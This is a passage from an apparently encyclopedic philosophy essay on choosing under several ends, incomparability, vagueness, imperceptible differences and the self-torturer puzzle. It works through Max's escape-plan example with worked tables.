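When someone has more than one goal, the strength of a reason depends on more than probability. In *The End-Relational Theory of ‘Ought’ and the Weight of Reasons* (2010), Evers builds an account of the strength of reasons to fit Finlay's theory. A fact is a reason for an act if it helps to explain why the act makes an end more likely. A pool player who wants to pocket the ball has a reason to chalk the cue, because chalk stops the tip from slipping. The player has most reason to do whatever the reasons together make most likely to succeed. If there is only one end, this agrees with Finlay's account of what the player ought to do. But suppose one fact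 makes a minor end almost certain, and another gives a fair chance of achieving something far more important. The second fact may be the stronger reason even though the probability is lower. Evers concludes that the account lacks a measure of each end's importance, which probability cannot supply.

Combining Max's ends into a single goal can give a clear answer, but only by ignoring part of what he wants. If his goal is to escape and save at least $6,000, the crowd has a 0.50 chance of achieving it and the door has none, but escaping with less than $6,000 counts for nothing. If his goal is to escape and save at least $2,000, the door is better, with a 0.70 chance to the crowd's 0.50, but any savings above $2,000 count for nothing. Two ends can also be incompatible, in which case no act could achieve the combination.

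In *Oughts and ends*, Finlay (2008) calls a judgement "decision-theoretic", and not strictly instrumental, when people judge a means to one end by its effect on their other ends. The simplest way to fit such judgements into the theory is to treat them as claims about what one ought to do to maximise expected value. This restores a single end, but Max cannot calculate expected value without knowing how much freedom a given amount of money is worth.

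Let w be the weight he gives to escaping and 1 − w the weight he gives to the money. A plan's score is then

w × chance of escape + (1 − w) × share of the money saved.

| Plan | Score if w = 0.60 | Score if w = 0.667 | Score if w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back door | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.575 |
| Back door with an extra $100 | 0.504 | 0.537 | 0.578 |
| Crowd | 0.540 | 0.533 | 0.525 |
| Staying put | 0.060 | 0.067 | 0.075 |

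If w is exactly two thirds, the original door and the crowd tie, and the extra $100 breaks the tie in the door's favor. But perhaps the facts about Max only narrow w to somewhere between 0.60 and 0.75. The crowd then does better at the lower weights in that range, and the door does better at the higher ones. The extra $100 lowers the weight at which the door overtakes the crowd only from 0.667 to 0.661, so each still does better on part of the range. The small-improvement test therefore gives the same result as before.

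Escape matters more than money on every weight in that range, so agreeing on which goal matters more does not settle what Max ought to do. Sometimes knowing which goal matters more is enough, as in an example from Finlay's *‘Ought’: Out of Order*. If you want to attend your daughter's wedding and also to watch a football match live, you ought to go to the wedding, and you can see this without knowing exactly how much more the wedding matters.

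Max might find a weight by appealing to some further end. Finlay imagines him hesitating between freedom and his moral obligations, and suggests he could be looking for the choice that will make him happiest in the long run, that he will regret least, or that will spare his loved ones the most suffering. What he ought to do would then be relative to that end. Evers replies that there may be no further end to appeal to, for instance when prudence conflicts with morality, and that even if there is one, the strengths of reasons relative to it may not match people's judgements about them.

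Finlay accepts the consequence for an extreme case. Cepheus, a king in Greek myth, must sacrifice either his kingdom or his daughter Andromeda. If these were his only two ends, the question of which he ought to choose would have no intelligible meaning on Finlay's theory. Cepheus could still deliberate, because deciding what to do is different from working out what one ought to do, and Finlay adds that people need the ability to decide anyway to deal with ties. His reply is consistent, but he concedes a lot. People turn to the word "ought" most anxiously when the things they care about conflict, and the theory then gives an answer only if they also care about something that settles the conflict. Evers, in *Subjectivist Theories of Normative Language*, counts judgements made in light of several ends among the theory's new problems, but still ranks it above every other account that does without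 objective normative facts.

Goal Theory may not avoid the difficulty, even though Carrier measures every outcome by a single standard, the satisfaction of a rational and informed person. Correcting Max's beliefs and inferences might not give him an exact rate at which he would trade freedom for money. If a fully informed Max would still be torn between the two, no plan best serves what he would want most.

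Gaps can also appear when there is only one goal. Suppose Max wants to be far from the city by nightfall. The door gives him a 0.70 chance of getting 50 miles away, which is clearly far. The crowd gives him a 0.80 chance of getting 12 miles away, which is a borderline case. The crowd is better if 12 miles counts as far; otherwise the door is better. This remains true if the door's chance rises to 0.71.

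Imprecise probabilities can also prevent a ranking. Max's evidence might show only that the door's chance of success is between 0.60 and 0.80 and the crowd's between 0.65 and 0.75. If any combination of values within those ranges fits the evidence, neither plan ranks above the other, and adding 0.01 to both ends of the door's range doesn't change that. Estimates of an act's effects on the far future raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

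### Four explanations of hard comparisons

Philosophers mostly agree on which comparisons are hard, but not on why. *Vague Comparisons* (Constantinescu 2016) begins with a teacher in Russia who reportedly stabbed a friend to death in a drunken argument over whether poetry or prose is the greater form of literature. Anyone who thinks no fact could have settled the argument has to explain why there is no such fact.

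Joseph Raz accepts the small-improvement test and concludes that Max's two plans are incomparable, since neither is better and they are not equally good. He treats the failure of a small improvement to decide between two options as the mark of incomparability. Both plans are still better than staying put, so Max's reasons narrow his options to these two but do not favor either.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denies that bearers of value are ever incomparable and argues that they can compare in more ways than people usually assume. Besides being better, worse or equally good, two things can be what Chang calls "on a par". One argument for this view starts with versions of the back-door plan that all save $2,000 but whose chance of escape rises from 0 in steps of 0.001. The crowd is clearly better than the version with no chance of escape, and so comparable with it.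 It is hard to believe that adding 0.001 to the chance could make a plan that is comparable with the crowd incomparable with it. If it never does, the version with a 0.70 chance is also comparable with the crowd. The small-improvement test rules out the three familiar relations for that pair, so a fourth must hold.

This argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something that is not a heap into a heap. That reasoning leads to the false conclusion that there are no heaps, so it is risky to rely on the claim that no single step matters. A defender of Raz can say that comparability ends somewhere along the series, but not at a sharp point.

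John Broome thinks vagueness explains all such cases. On this view, it is indeterminate which plan is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald, so it is not true that neither plan is better. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome points out that the problem also arises outside values. Sometimes neither of two colours seems redder than the other, but they do not seem equally red either.

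Broome's best-known argument can be applied to the same series of back-door plans. The crowd is better than the plans with the lowest chances of escape, and the plans with the highest chances are better than the crowd. Suppose that for a middle stretch of plans, neither the plan nor the crowd is better. The upper edge of that stretch should be vague, because it would be strange if a rise of 0.001 in the chance of escape made the plan better. For a plan on this edge, it is false that the crowd is better and indeterminate whether the plan is better. But according to Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The plan would then be better than the crowd, which contradicts the assumption that it is borderline. So there cannot be both a vague edge and a middle stretch where definitely neither is better.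 Broome keeps the vague edge and concludes that the whole middle stretch is vague.

This argument depends on the collapsing principle, which does not hold for all comparisons. If Ann has somewhat more money than Bob, it is false that he is much richer than she is, and it may be indeterminate whether she is much richer than he is. It does not follow that she is much richer. Broome intends the principle only for plain comparatives such as "better than" and "redder than", but critics have offered counterexamples to those too. Other arguments for vagueness do not use the principle. For example, Luke Elson's *Incommensurability as vagueness* argues without it that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons.

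Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue that a ranking exists even in hard comparisons. They defend a principle called Comparability, which covers every comparative expression in natural language: if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The opening condition excludes absurd comparisons, such as whether the square root of two is at least as tall as the Eiffel Tower, because a number isn't as tall as anything, including itself. But Max's plans can both be good ways of serving his aims, so by Comparability one must be at least as good as the other.

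Part of their case is that Comparability explains inferences that seem plainly valid. If one plan is good and another is not good, it seems to follow that the good one is better. They call this principle Strong Monotonicity, and it follows from Comparability in a few steps:

1. Suppose x is good and y is not good.
2. Anything at least as good as a good thing is itself good, so y is not at least as good as x.
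3. By Comparability, x is therefore at least as good as y.
4. Since x is at least as good as y, but y is not at least as good as x, x is better than y.

Strong Monotonicity is hard to reconcile with the small-improvement test. Suppose the door with the extra $100 is a good plan and the original door is not. Strong Monotonicity then implies that the crowd is better than the original door if the crowd is a good plan, and worse than the improved door if it is not. Either way, one of the judgements that made the comparison look hard is false.

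*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) answers the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that things can be incomparable in value. A defender of incomparability can accept the second step above and reject the third. If the crowd is good and the original door is not, then the door is not at least as good as the crowd, but without Comparability it doesn't follow that the crowd is better. The defender must then say that a good plan need not be better than one that isn't good, which sounds wrong. Those who accept Comparability must say that at least one firm judgement in every small-improvement case is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. Neither consequence is obviously bad enough to justify rejecting the view that leads to it.

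It is also unclear whether a principle about words could settle what Max has reason to do. Dorr and his co-authors partly anticipate this objection by applying their principles to phrases such as "more reason" as well as to "better". Anyone who accepts their view must therefore say that Max has more reason to choose one plan than the other, or equal reason to choose each.

The four explanations have different consequences for the claim that Max ought to use the back door:

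| Explanation | How the door and the crowd compare | "Max ought to use the back door" |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Neither is better and they are not equally good | False |
| Parity | They are on a par | False |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Indeterminate |
| Comparability | One is better or they are equally good, though perhaps nobody can tell which | True if the door is better, otherwise false |

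On all four, Max ought to use the door or join the crowd, because each is better than staying put. Under vagueness, some plan scores higher than all the others at almost every weight between 0.60 and 0.75, so it is close to true that there is a particular plan Max ought to follow, although no fact settles which. In a tie, there is definitely no such plan.

### Optimal and maximal options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes two ways in which an option can come out on top:

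- An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available option.
- An option is maximal if no available option is better than it.

If Max's two plans are incomparable, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other, but both are maximal, because nothing is better than either. Jitendranath explains in *Optimization and Beyond* that a finite set of options always contains an optimal one if every pair is comparable and "better than" never runs in a circle. The second condition alone guarantees a maximal option.

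A person ought to take an optimal option unless it ties with another. A maximal option need not be at least as good as every other option, so being maximal can show at most that it is permitted. This distinction matters only when there are several maximal options. If there are finitely many options, "better than" is transitive, and only one option is maximal, then that option is better than all the others and the person ought to take it.

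Sen holds that choosing a maximal option is rationally justified, and suggests treating unranked maximal options as if they were equally good. This works for a single choice but cannot give a stable ranking. If Max treats the original door as equal to the crowd in one choice, and the improved door as equal to the crowd in another, the two doors would then have to be equal, although the improved one is $100 better.

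Jitendranath tests Sen's proposal against particular cases and prior principles, and rejects it. Jitendranath concludes that when options are incomparable, an agent who cannot optimise faces a hard choice, meaning one with no rationally justified answer. Circular rankings are easier, in Jitendranath's view. If a is better than b, b is better than c and c is better than a, no option is even maximal, since each is worse than another, but it is reasonable to treat the three alike and take any of them.

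Being maximal may not be enough, because an option can qualify simply by being hard to compare with anything. Compromises give another reason for doubt. Suppose Max could also leave over the roof, with a 0.60 chance of escape and $3,900 saved. The roof scores 0.516 if w is 0.60, 0.530 if w is 0.667 and 0.548 if w is 0.75. It beats the door at the lowest weight and the crowd at the highest, so neither rival is better at every weight, and the roof is maximal. Yet at every weight in the range, either the door or the crowd scores higher than the roof.

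The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test. He represents an agent as having several permissible ways of assigning numbers to options, together with every weighted average of them, and allows only options that are optimal on at least one. This test allows the door and the crowd but rules out the roof. That seems right if Max's only difficulty is that nothing fixes how much his money matters, because he would think the roof a mistake however he resolved that question. Averaging the weights would not make the roof permissible, because any average of weights between 0.60 and 0.75 also lies in that range.

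### A promise that may not have been a promise

If vagueness is the right explanation, people need advice for cases in which no fact settles what they ought to do. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, adapts an example from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. You may have promised to vote for Mary in a party election, but then you learn that Fred's policies are much better. In the original version, you cannot remember whether you promised, because the conversation took place some time ago at a lively party. In Williams's version, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. You know all the underlying facts, but they do not settle whether you promised.

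Suppose also that you must keep your promises whatever the consequences. Then you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to, but this doesn't help you decide when it is indeterminate whether you promised. Williams wants an account of the "decision ought", which is meant to give advice people can act on.

Such cases are hard to avoid. A moral rule may contain vague words such as "promise" or "person". Even if morality were perfectly precise and required people to keep their promises, what it required would be vague whenever someone made a vague promise, such as not to work at weekends. Weighing different values creates further cases. Williams describes a driver with a bag of donated goods who can turn left to an arts charity or right to a homeless charity, and agrees with Broome that there may be no fact about how much artistic activity is worth one fewer night of someone sleeping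 rough. Moral permissibility also seems to have borderline cases. Taking a drop of someone's blood may be permissible and taking all of it is not, but no single drop seems to make the difference.

#### Treating indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty

The simplest approach is to advise you as if you had forgotten whether you promised. This makes sense if there is a hidden fact to be uncertain about. Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, epistemicism, implies that there is one. On this theory, every vague word has a sharp boundary, so either you promised or you didn't, but people cannot know where the boundary lies. Its position depends on how a whole community uses the word, and small differences in usage would have moved it, so even a correct judgement about a borderline case could easily have been wrong.

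The advice still depends on the kind of uncertainty. Williams considers an outcome that is a borderline case of having a certain feature, and that is worth 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can bring about this outcome or do something else with an expected value of 0.8. If the uncertainty is about a matter of fact, and the agent thinks each possibility equally likely, the borderline outcome has an expected value of only 0.5, so the agent can work out that they ought to choose the other act.

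If the uncertainty is about what is valuable, Williams thinks the agent should leave these doubts out of the calculation and use whichever value is correct, 1 or 0. The agent ought to bring about the borderline outcome if the value is 1 and choose the rival if it is 0, but cannot find out which it is. Williams leans towards treating vagueness in moral rules as factual uncertainty but knows of no decisive argument for doing so. The contrast with factual uncertainty also depends on the disputed view that one should not average over moral uncertainty. Averaging would give 0.5 in both cases.

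Hard comparisons between values cause a further problem. According to Chang, the driver with the donated goods may go to either charity. If the driver is merely uncertain which charity is better and has exact degrees of confidence, both choices can be permissible only if their expected values are equal. Adding a penny to one donation would then break the tie, but it would not end the driver's quandary, so ordinary uncertainty with exact probabilities fails the small-improvement test. Imprecise degrees of confidence might pass the test, though philosophers disagree about how to make decisions with them.

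Williams's main objection to Williamson's version is that the meaning of "permissible" is too stable for it. In a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, Earth has a twin where people use "permissible" just as we do to guide action and to praise and blame. People's use of the word tracks the consequences of acts on Earth and Kant's categorical imperative on Twin Earth. Visitors from Earth would naturally think that the inhabitants disagreed with them about what is permissible, not that they meant something else by the word. If the visitors are right, even a large change in usage does not change the word's meaning. Williamson's theory requires small changes in usage to shift the meaning, because those shifts are its explanation of why nobody can know where the boundary lies. Williams finds the intuition just as strong when the two communities differ only over borderline cases,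 which counts against the suggestion that the meaning is stable on a large scale but still shifts slightly.

The objection has less force against a goal-relative theory. On Finlay's account, speakers with different ends in mind can make compatible claims with the same sentence, and much moral disagreement is a conflict of attitudes and demands. A follower of Finlay can therefore explain why the visitors would argue, without having to grant that "permissible" has the same content on both planets. Williams recommends a theory derived from work by Elizabeth Barnes and others to those who want to keep both the stable meaning and the ordinary uncertainty. On this theory, indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world and does not come from shifting usage. Epistemicism also implies that there are moral truths nobody could know, which some philosophers think impossible.

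#### Changing the logic

On other theories, a claim need not be exactly one of true or false. A borderline claim is neither true nor false on gap theories, both on glut theories, and true to some degree between 0 and 1 on degree theories.

These theories sometimes remove the practical problem. Williams illustrates this with a bower bird that values only blue objects, each worth 1. By pecking to the right, it can create one clearly blue object. By pecking to the left, it can create two that are borderline blue. If the value of an outcome is the number of blue objects in it, the value of pecking left is indeterminate. But suppose its value is the number of objects of which it is true that they are blue, or on degree theories the sum of the degrees to which they are blue. Each theory then gives a definite answer:

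| Theory | Added value of two borderline objects | Added value of one clearly blue object | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Gluts | 2 | 1 | Left |
| Degrees, each object blue to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | Left |
| Degrees, each object blue to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | Right |

In classical logic, the number of blue objects equals the number of objects of which it is true that they are blue. The two counts can differ only when borderline claims have an unusual truth value. One can reword a rule about promises in the same way, so that it forbids making it true that you have broken a promise. The rule then permits voting for Fred on a gap theory, where it isn't true that the vote breaks a promise, but forbids it on a glut theory, where it is true. It seems odd that your duty to Mary should depend on a dispute in logic about vagueness.

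Rewording the rule does not help the driver with the donated goods, because the indeterminacy comes from how two values combine, not from a vague word. For such cases, Williams asks when an act is permissible in the sense that matters for advice. A theory that forbade every available act would be useless, so defenders of gaps should allow an act unless it is true that the act is impermissible, and defenders of gluts should allow an act if it is true that the act is permissible. Both will say that the driver may go to either charity.

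This is too generous. Suppose you have promised to bring the bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. Bringing the spoon definitely keeps the promise, but it is indeterminate whether bringing the fork does. Surely you should bring the spoon, yet on both theories either is permissible. Degree theories can avoid this mistake with the rule that you should choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. That rule favours the spoon over the fork, and would favour the fork over a red knife. Williams therefore thinks degree theories do best of the three, but notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, is known to give bad results.

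#### Making up one's mind

Williams's own proposal keeps classical logic. A vague word has many admissible "sharpenings", each of which draws a precise boundary. A claim is indeterminate if it is true on some sharpenings and false on others. One sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which. For the purpose of advice, a choice is permissible as long as it is not determinately impermissible, so you may vote for either Mary or Fred.

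But this choice, unlike one between two equally good cards, affects later choices. According to Williams, you have to make up your mind whether what you said at the party was a promise. If you decide that it was, you form the belief that such remarks are promises and commit yourself to acting accordingly on later occasions. Someone who decided one way today and the other way tomorrow could end up definitely worse off. For Max, making up his mind would mean settling on a weight, say 0.75, and using it whenever freedom and money conflict.

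Williams argues that voting for Mary is permissible, even though it is indeterminate whether you ought to have done so, because a critic could blame you only by claiming that you made no promise. The critic would then be taking sides on the indeterminate question, just as you did. Gap and glut theorists cannot use this defence. A gap theorist who votes for Mary rejects the claim that doing so is permissible, and a glut theorist believes that it is impermissible, so their own views give grounds for criticising their choice.

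The proposal also explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. Once you decide that you promised, you think voting for Fred would have been wrong, but you know you could just as easily have decided the other way. You believe you did the right thing by an unreliable method. Williams compares this to getting a good cup of coffee from an unreliable machine.

In the case of the spoon and the fork, Williams's definition permits bringing the fork, as the gap and glut theories did, because doing so is not determinately impermissible. Williams adds that a moral agent will bring the spoon, because only the spoon is a reliable way of keeping the promise. This is the right result, but it comes from a separate ideal of reliability rather than from the definition of permissibility. It is fair to ask why people who want advice should not be told that they ought to bring the spoon.

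Williams does not choose among the three approaches. Each deals only with indeterminacy, but many decisions also involve ordinary ignorance. Max may not know how many officers are in the alley, and there may also be no fact about how much his money matters compared with his freedom. Williams leaves a theory that handles both to future work.

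## When one action is better by too little to detect

Suppose Max cares only about escaping, and his chance of success is 0.701 through the back door and 0.700 through the crowd. The door is slightly better, so the options are not tied, and they are easy to rank. By Finlay's formula, Max ought to use the door, but he could treat the two routes as equal all his life and never discover the difference. We can then ask whether he is still required to use the door if he cannot discover that it is better. This is a separate question from how undetectable differences affect a ranking.

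### How a difference can escape notice

Instruments can detect some differences that people cannot perceive. Two cups of water may look equally full when one holds a drop more, but a laboratory balance can measure the difference in seconds.

Other differences could be detected only by a test too large to be practical. The difference between Max's two chances of escape is an example. Sending a great many people out by each route and counting the arrests could reveal the door's advantage, but no single escape is worth such a large experiment.

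Some differences may also be impossible for any test to reveal. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden imagines two things whose heights differ by a Planck length, a distance so small that the laws of nature may rule out measuring it. Hedden still denies that they are exactly the same height. Nobody would define "exactly as hot as" to mean that some thermometer cannot tell two things apart, and Hedden thinks it is just as wrong to define other kinds of equality by what a device or a person can detect.

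### Testing 0.701 against 0.700

Researchers who compare two success rates usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, which they call 5% significance. They also want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, which they call 80% power. If p and q are the two chances of success, each option then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

trials. The number 7.85 comes from the two standards, and stricter standards would raise it. For the door and the crowd, the square brackets come to 0.4196 and the divisor is 0.000001, so n is about 3.3 million.

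| Chances of success | Trials needed of each option |
|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 | about 80 |
| 0.75 and 0.70 | about 1,250 |
| 0.71 and 0.70 | about 33,000 |
| 0.701 and 0.700 | about 3.3 million |
| 0.80000 and 0.79999 | about 25 billion |

Detecting a difference one-tenth as large requires a test about a hundred times larger. The test in the bottom row would need about 50 billion escapes in all, or about six for every person alive.

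If Max wrongly chooses the crowd, he lowers his chance of getting away by only 0.1 percentage points, and he might lose more than that by hesitating in the hallway. But if a million people in his position all choose the crowd, the police will catch about 300,000 of them instead of 299,000. Even with a million trials of each route, a test at the 5% level would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference.

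These standards govern when to announce a difference, not when to act on one. A person who has to choose anyway can take the route that has done better so far. They would choose the door about 94% of the time after a million trials of each route, but after only a thousand of each, this method would be barely more reliable than tossing a coin.

### Whether the goal registers the difference

Now suppose the two options are medical treatments, one with a 0.701 chance of saving a patient's life and the other with a 0.700 chance. If the goal is to save lives, choosing the weaker treatment for a million patients will lead to about a thousand more deaths. No doctor will be able to say which patients would have lived, and perhaps nobody will ever run a trial large enough to detect the difference. Each of those deaths is still a failure to achieve the goal, even if nobody traces it to the choice of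 treatment.

When the goal is a feeling, however, a difference that nobody ever feels is irrelevant. Suppose someone wants only to be comfortable, and two mattresses differ in thickness by a thousandth of a millimetre. If nobody who lies on them ever feels any different, they serve the goal exactly equally. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) makes the same point about pain. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, so an imperceptible harm would have to be an imperceptible pain, which Kagan finds hard to take seriously. A stronger electric current may make a person's neurons fire faster, but Kagan sees no harm in it if the person feels no worse.

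Hedden replies that a person can feel a difference without being able to notice it. An animal might be unable to make any judgement about how its pains compare. It could not tell mild pain from severe pain, yet the severe pain would surely be worse for it. People can compare their pains, but imperfectly, so one pain might be slightly worse than another without their being able to tell. The mattresses are equally good only if they feel exactly the same, and a sleeper's failure to report a difference does not prove that they do.

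Under Goal Theory, two acts are tied when an informed person would find their results equally satisfying. The door and the crowd are not tied on that ground, since Max will certainly feel the difference between freedom and prison. But he cannot detect a difference in his chances. If an informed Max knows the exact chances, he will prefer the door, and taking the crowd is very slightly wrong by Clarke's measure. However, Clarke requires only that Max be sufficiently informed, not omniscient. If that means knowing only what people could reasonably find out, the informed Max has no preference, and both acts are right.

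In the medical case, a health minister may never feel any different for choosing the weaker treatment, even though a thousand more people die. Carrier can answer that what matters is how satisfied the minister would be with true beliefs, and that a compassionate person who knew about the thousand deaths would not be content with the choice. But this gives the plausible verdict, that the minister ought to choose the better treatment, only if being informed includes knowing a fact that nobody has discovered. Otherwise, the two treatments are tied under Goal Theory, and the thousand deaths do not affect what the minister ought to do.

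### Why undetectable differences are not ties

Undetectable differences cannot all be treated as ties, because exact equality is transitive and being unable to tell things apart is not. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. But someone who cannot tell a from b, or b from c, may still be able to tell a from c. If every undetectable difference were a tie, the disjunctive ought would apply, and it would be true that Max ought to use the door or join the crowd.

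Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive too. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, the economist's measure of how much someone prefers an option. In the simplest version of the resulting theory, each option has a value v, and there is a threshold t. One option counts as better than another when

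v(a) > v(b) + t.

If neither option is better than the other by more than a threshold t, they are not noticeably different. A ranking with this structure is a semiorder. Luce also allows this threshold, the just noticeable difference, to vary with the level of utility, just as people can feel an extra gram in a light parcel but not in a heavy one.

Suppose Max's threshold is 0.010. He can leave by the door, through the crowd or down a fire escape, and his chances of success are 0.712, 0.706 and 0.700 respectively.

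| Pair | Difference | Does Max count one as better? |
|---|---|---|
| Door and crowd | 0.006 | No |
| Crowd and fire escape | 0.006 | No |
| Door and fire escape | 0.012 | Yes, the door |

Two options that are not noticeably different are not always equally good. If they were, the door would be as good as the crowd and the crowd as good as the fire escape, so the door would be as good as the fire escape. But Max can tell that the door is better than the fire escape.

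When all three routes are open, he may choose the door or the crowd, because no route is noticeably better than either, but not the fire escape, because the door is noticeably better than it. If someone locks the door, the fire escape becomes acceptable. If the crowd and the fire escape were exactly tied, both or neither would have been acceptable while the door was open.

A person who ignores each small difference can also lose a lot gradually. If Max starts with the door and accepts ten changes of plan that each lower his chance by 0.006, he ends with a chance of 0.652 without noticing any of the drops. He can protect himself by comparing every plan with the best one he has had, rather than with his current one. His chance will then never fall more than 0.010 below that of the best plan. One person can tolerate that loss once, but if a million people follow the same rule, there could be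 up to 10,000 extra failures.

In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed using just noticeable differences to measure welfare and so put Bentham's utilitarianism into practice (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018, *Weighted Utilitarianism*). But the number of differences counted can depend on which options are compared. Max can notice no difference between the door and the crowd, or between the crowd and the fire escape, but he can notice one between the door and the fire escape. Adding up the counts for neighbouring options gives zero, while comparing the door directly with the fire escape gives one.

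There may be no fixed threshold below which a difference can never be detected. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) describes a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, the reading must at some step change from 0 to 1, so a change of any size, however small, can sometimes alter it. Human senses also lack a sharp cut-off. Psychologists typically call a difference just noticeable when people identify the larger stimulus correctly 75% of the time, but people may do slightly better than chance with smaller differences. Someone who picks the heavier of two weights 51% of the time will say that they feel the same, but about 19,600 comparisons would usually be enough to show that the person is not just guessing.

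### The self-torturer

Undetectable differences cause the most trouble when they come in a long series and each brings a reward. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a person who wears a device that sends a constant electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and Quinn assumes that no two neighbouring settings feel different. The wearer first experiments freely with the dial. After that, once a week, the wearer may turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but can never turn it down again. White (2017) explains that at setting 1,000 the wearer has $10,000,000 and would give it all back to switch the device off.

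The puzzle then takes four steps:

1. Setting 1 feels the same as setting 0 and brings $10,000, so the wearer prefers 1 to 0.
2. Setting 2 feels the same as setting 1 and brings another $10,000, so the wearer prefers 2 to 1.
3. The same reasoning supports every further turn, up to setting 1,000.
4. But the wearer prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10,000,000.

These preferences run in a circle. For every setting, the wearer prefers some other one, so no setting is even maximal, and the wearer cannot follow a rule of taking the best option. If the wearer applies the rule only to the next turn, they will turn the dial every week and end up in agony.

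Quinn thinks that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. This is sound practical advice, but it is hard to justify by the wearer's own preferences. When the chosen week arrives, one more turn still looks better than stopping, and under the usual theory of rational choice, it is irrational to give up what one prefers, all things considered. The puzzle also interests people outside philosophy because many habits seem to share its structure. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses it to help explain why some people and governments are slow to act on climate change.

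#### Whether every neighbour can feel the same

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that the case is possible as Quinn describes it. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman retell, the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders, describes each one as "not painful", "slightly painful" and so on, and then sees how often each description came up at each setting. The records for the lowest and highest settings are very different, so some neighboring settings must have different records. The wearer might say "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% at one setting, then 96% and 4% at the next. A reasonable person would treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more on average, and would at some point find that $10,000 no longer makes up for the extra pain.

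By the usual standards, confirming the difference would take about 65,000 trials of each of those two settings. At a minute per trial, that is about 45 days of continuous shocks for each setting. The self-torturer's neighbouring settings may therefore really differ, but by too little to feel on any one occasion or to confirm in any experiment a person could bear.

Voorhoeve and Binmore develop the reply by asking what "feels the same" means. They call the wearer Alice and say that two settings feel the same to her only if she gives the same range of descriptions equally often at both. If every two neighbouring settings felt the same in this sense, and Alice felt no pain at 0, she would feel none at 1, none at 2, and so on up to 1,000. But at 1,000 she is in agony. They can still explain why Quinn's description seems natural. Perhaps Alice's sensations adjust to what came just before, so that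 settings 750 and 751 feel alike when she moves back and forth between them, but not when she reaches each one directly from 0. Or her memory of one setting may blend into her experience of the next.

Suppose pain and money can be measured on the same scale, and the pain at setting n is as bad for Alice as losing $15 × n².

| Setting | Money received | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
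| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | $3,000,000 | $1,350,000 | $1,650,000 |
| 333 | $3,330,000 | $1,663,335 | $1,666,665 |
| 334 | $3,340,000 | $1,673,340 | $1,666,660 |
| 667 | $6,670,000 | $6,673,335 | −$3,335 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $15,000,000 | −$5,000,000 |

Alice does best to stop at 333, and if she goes as far as 667, she would have done better never to start. She can't expect to find the best setting exactly, because it beats the next one by only the equivalent of $5. But she doesn't need to, since stopping anywhere between 300 and 366 leaves her worse off by the equivalent of less than $17,000. If she ignores a little extra pain every week, however, she will keep going and end up far worse off than if she had never started.

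The conclusion does not depend on the particular formula. If the whole series costs Alice more than $10,000,000 in pain, then its 1,000 steps cost more than $10,000 each on average, so at least one step is a bad bargain. This requires only that the costs of the steps add up to the cost of the series.

#### Small costs that people round down to nothing

In Erik Carlson's version of the puzzle, Alice can sometimes feel the extra pain but thinks it so slight that $10,000 always outweighs it. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace her thinking to a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein found in experiments. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the similar respect and decide by the other. At setting 10, Alice might have $100,000 and a 0.18 chance of slight discomfort at any given time. At setting 11, she would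 have $110,000 and a 0.19 chance. She treats the two chances as the same and chooses setting 11 for the extra money. When she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, the difference in pain is too large to ignore, and she prefers setting 0.

The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, because few situations present people with a thousand small losses in a row. For situations that do, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing each setting with a distant one. Alice could ask how much money at setting 0 would be as good for her as moving to setting 11, and answer $60,000. She might also be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749. Setting 11 is then better than setting 749. Pricing every candidate setting this way always gives a ranking without circles, because numbers can always be put in order, so the method cannot prove that her original preferences were irrational. Better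 evidence is that those preferences lead her to a result she hates, and that Tversky's subjects typically thought they had made a mistake when they learned that their own choices were intransitive.

#### Tenenbaum and Raffman's vague projects

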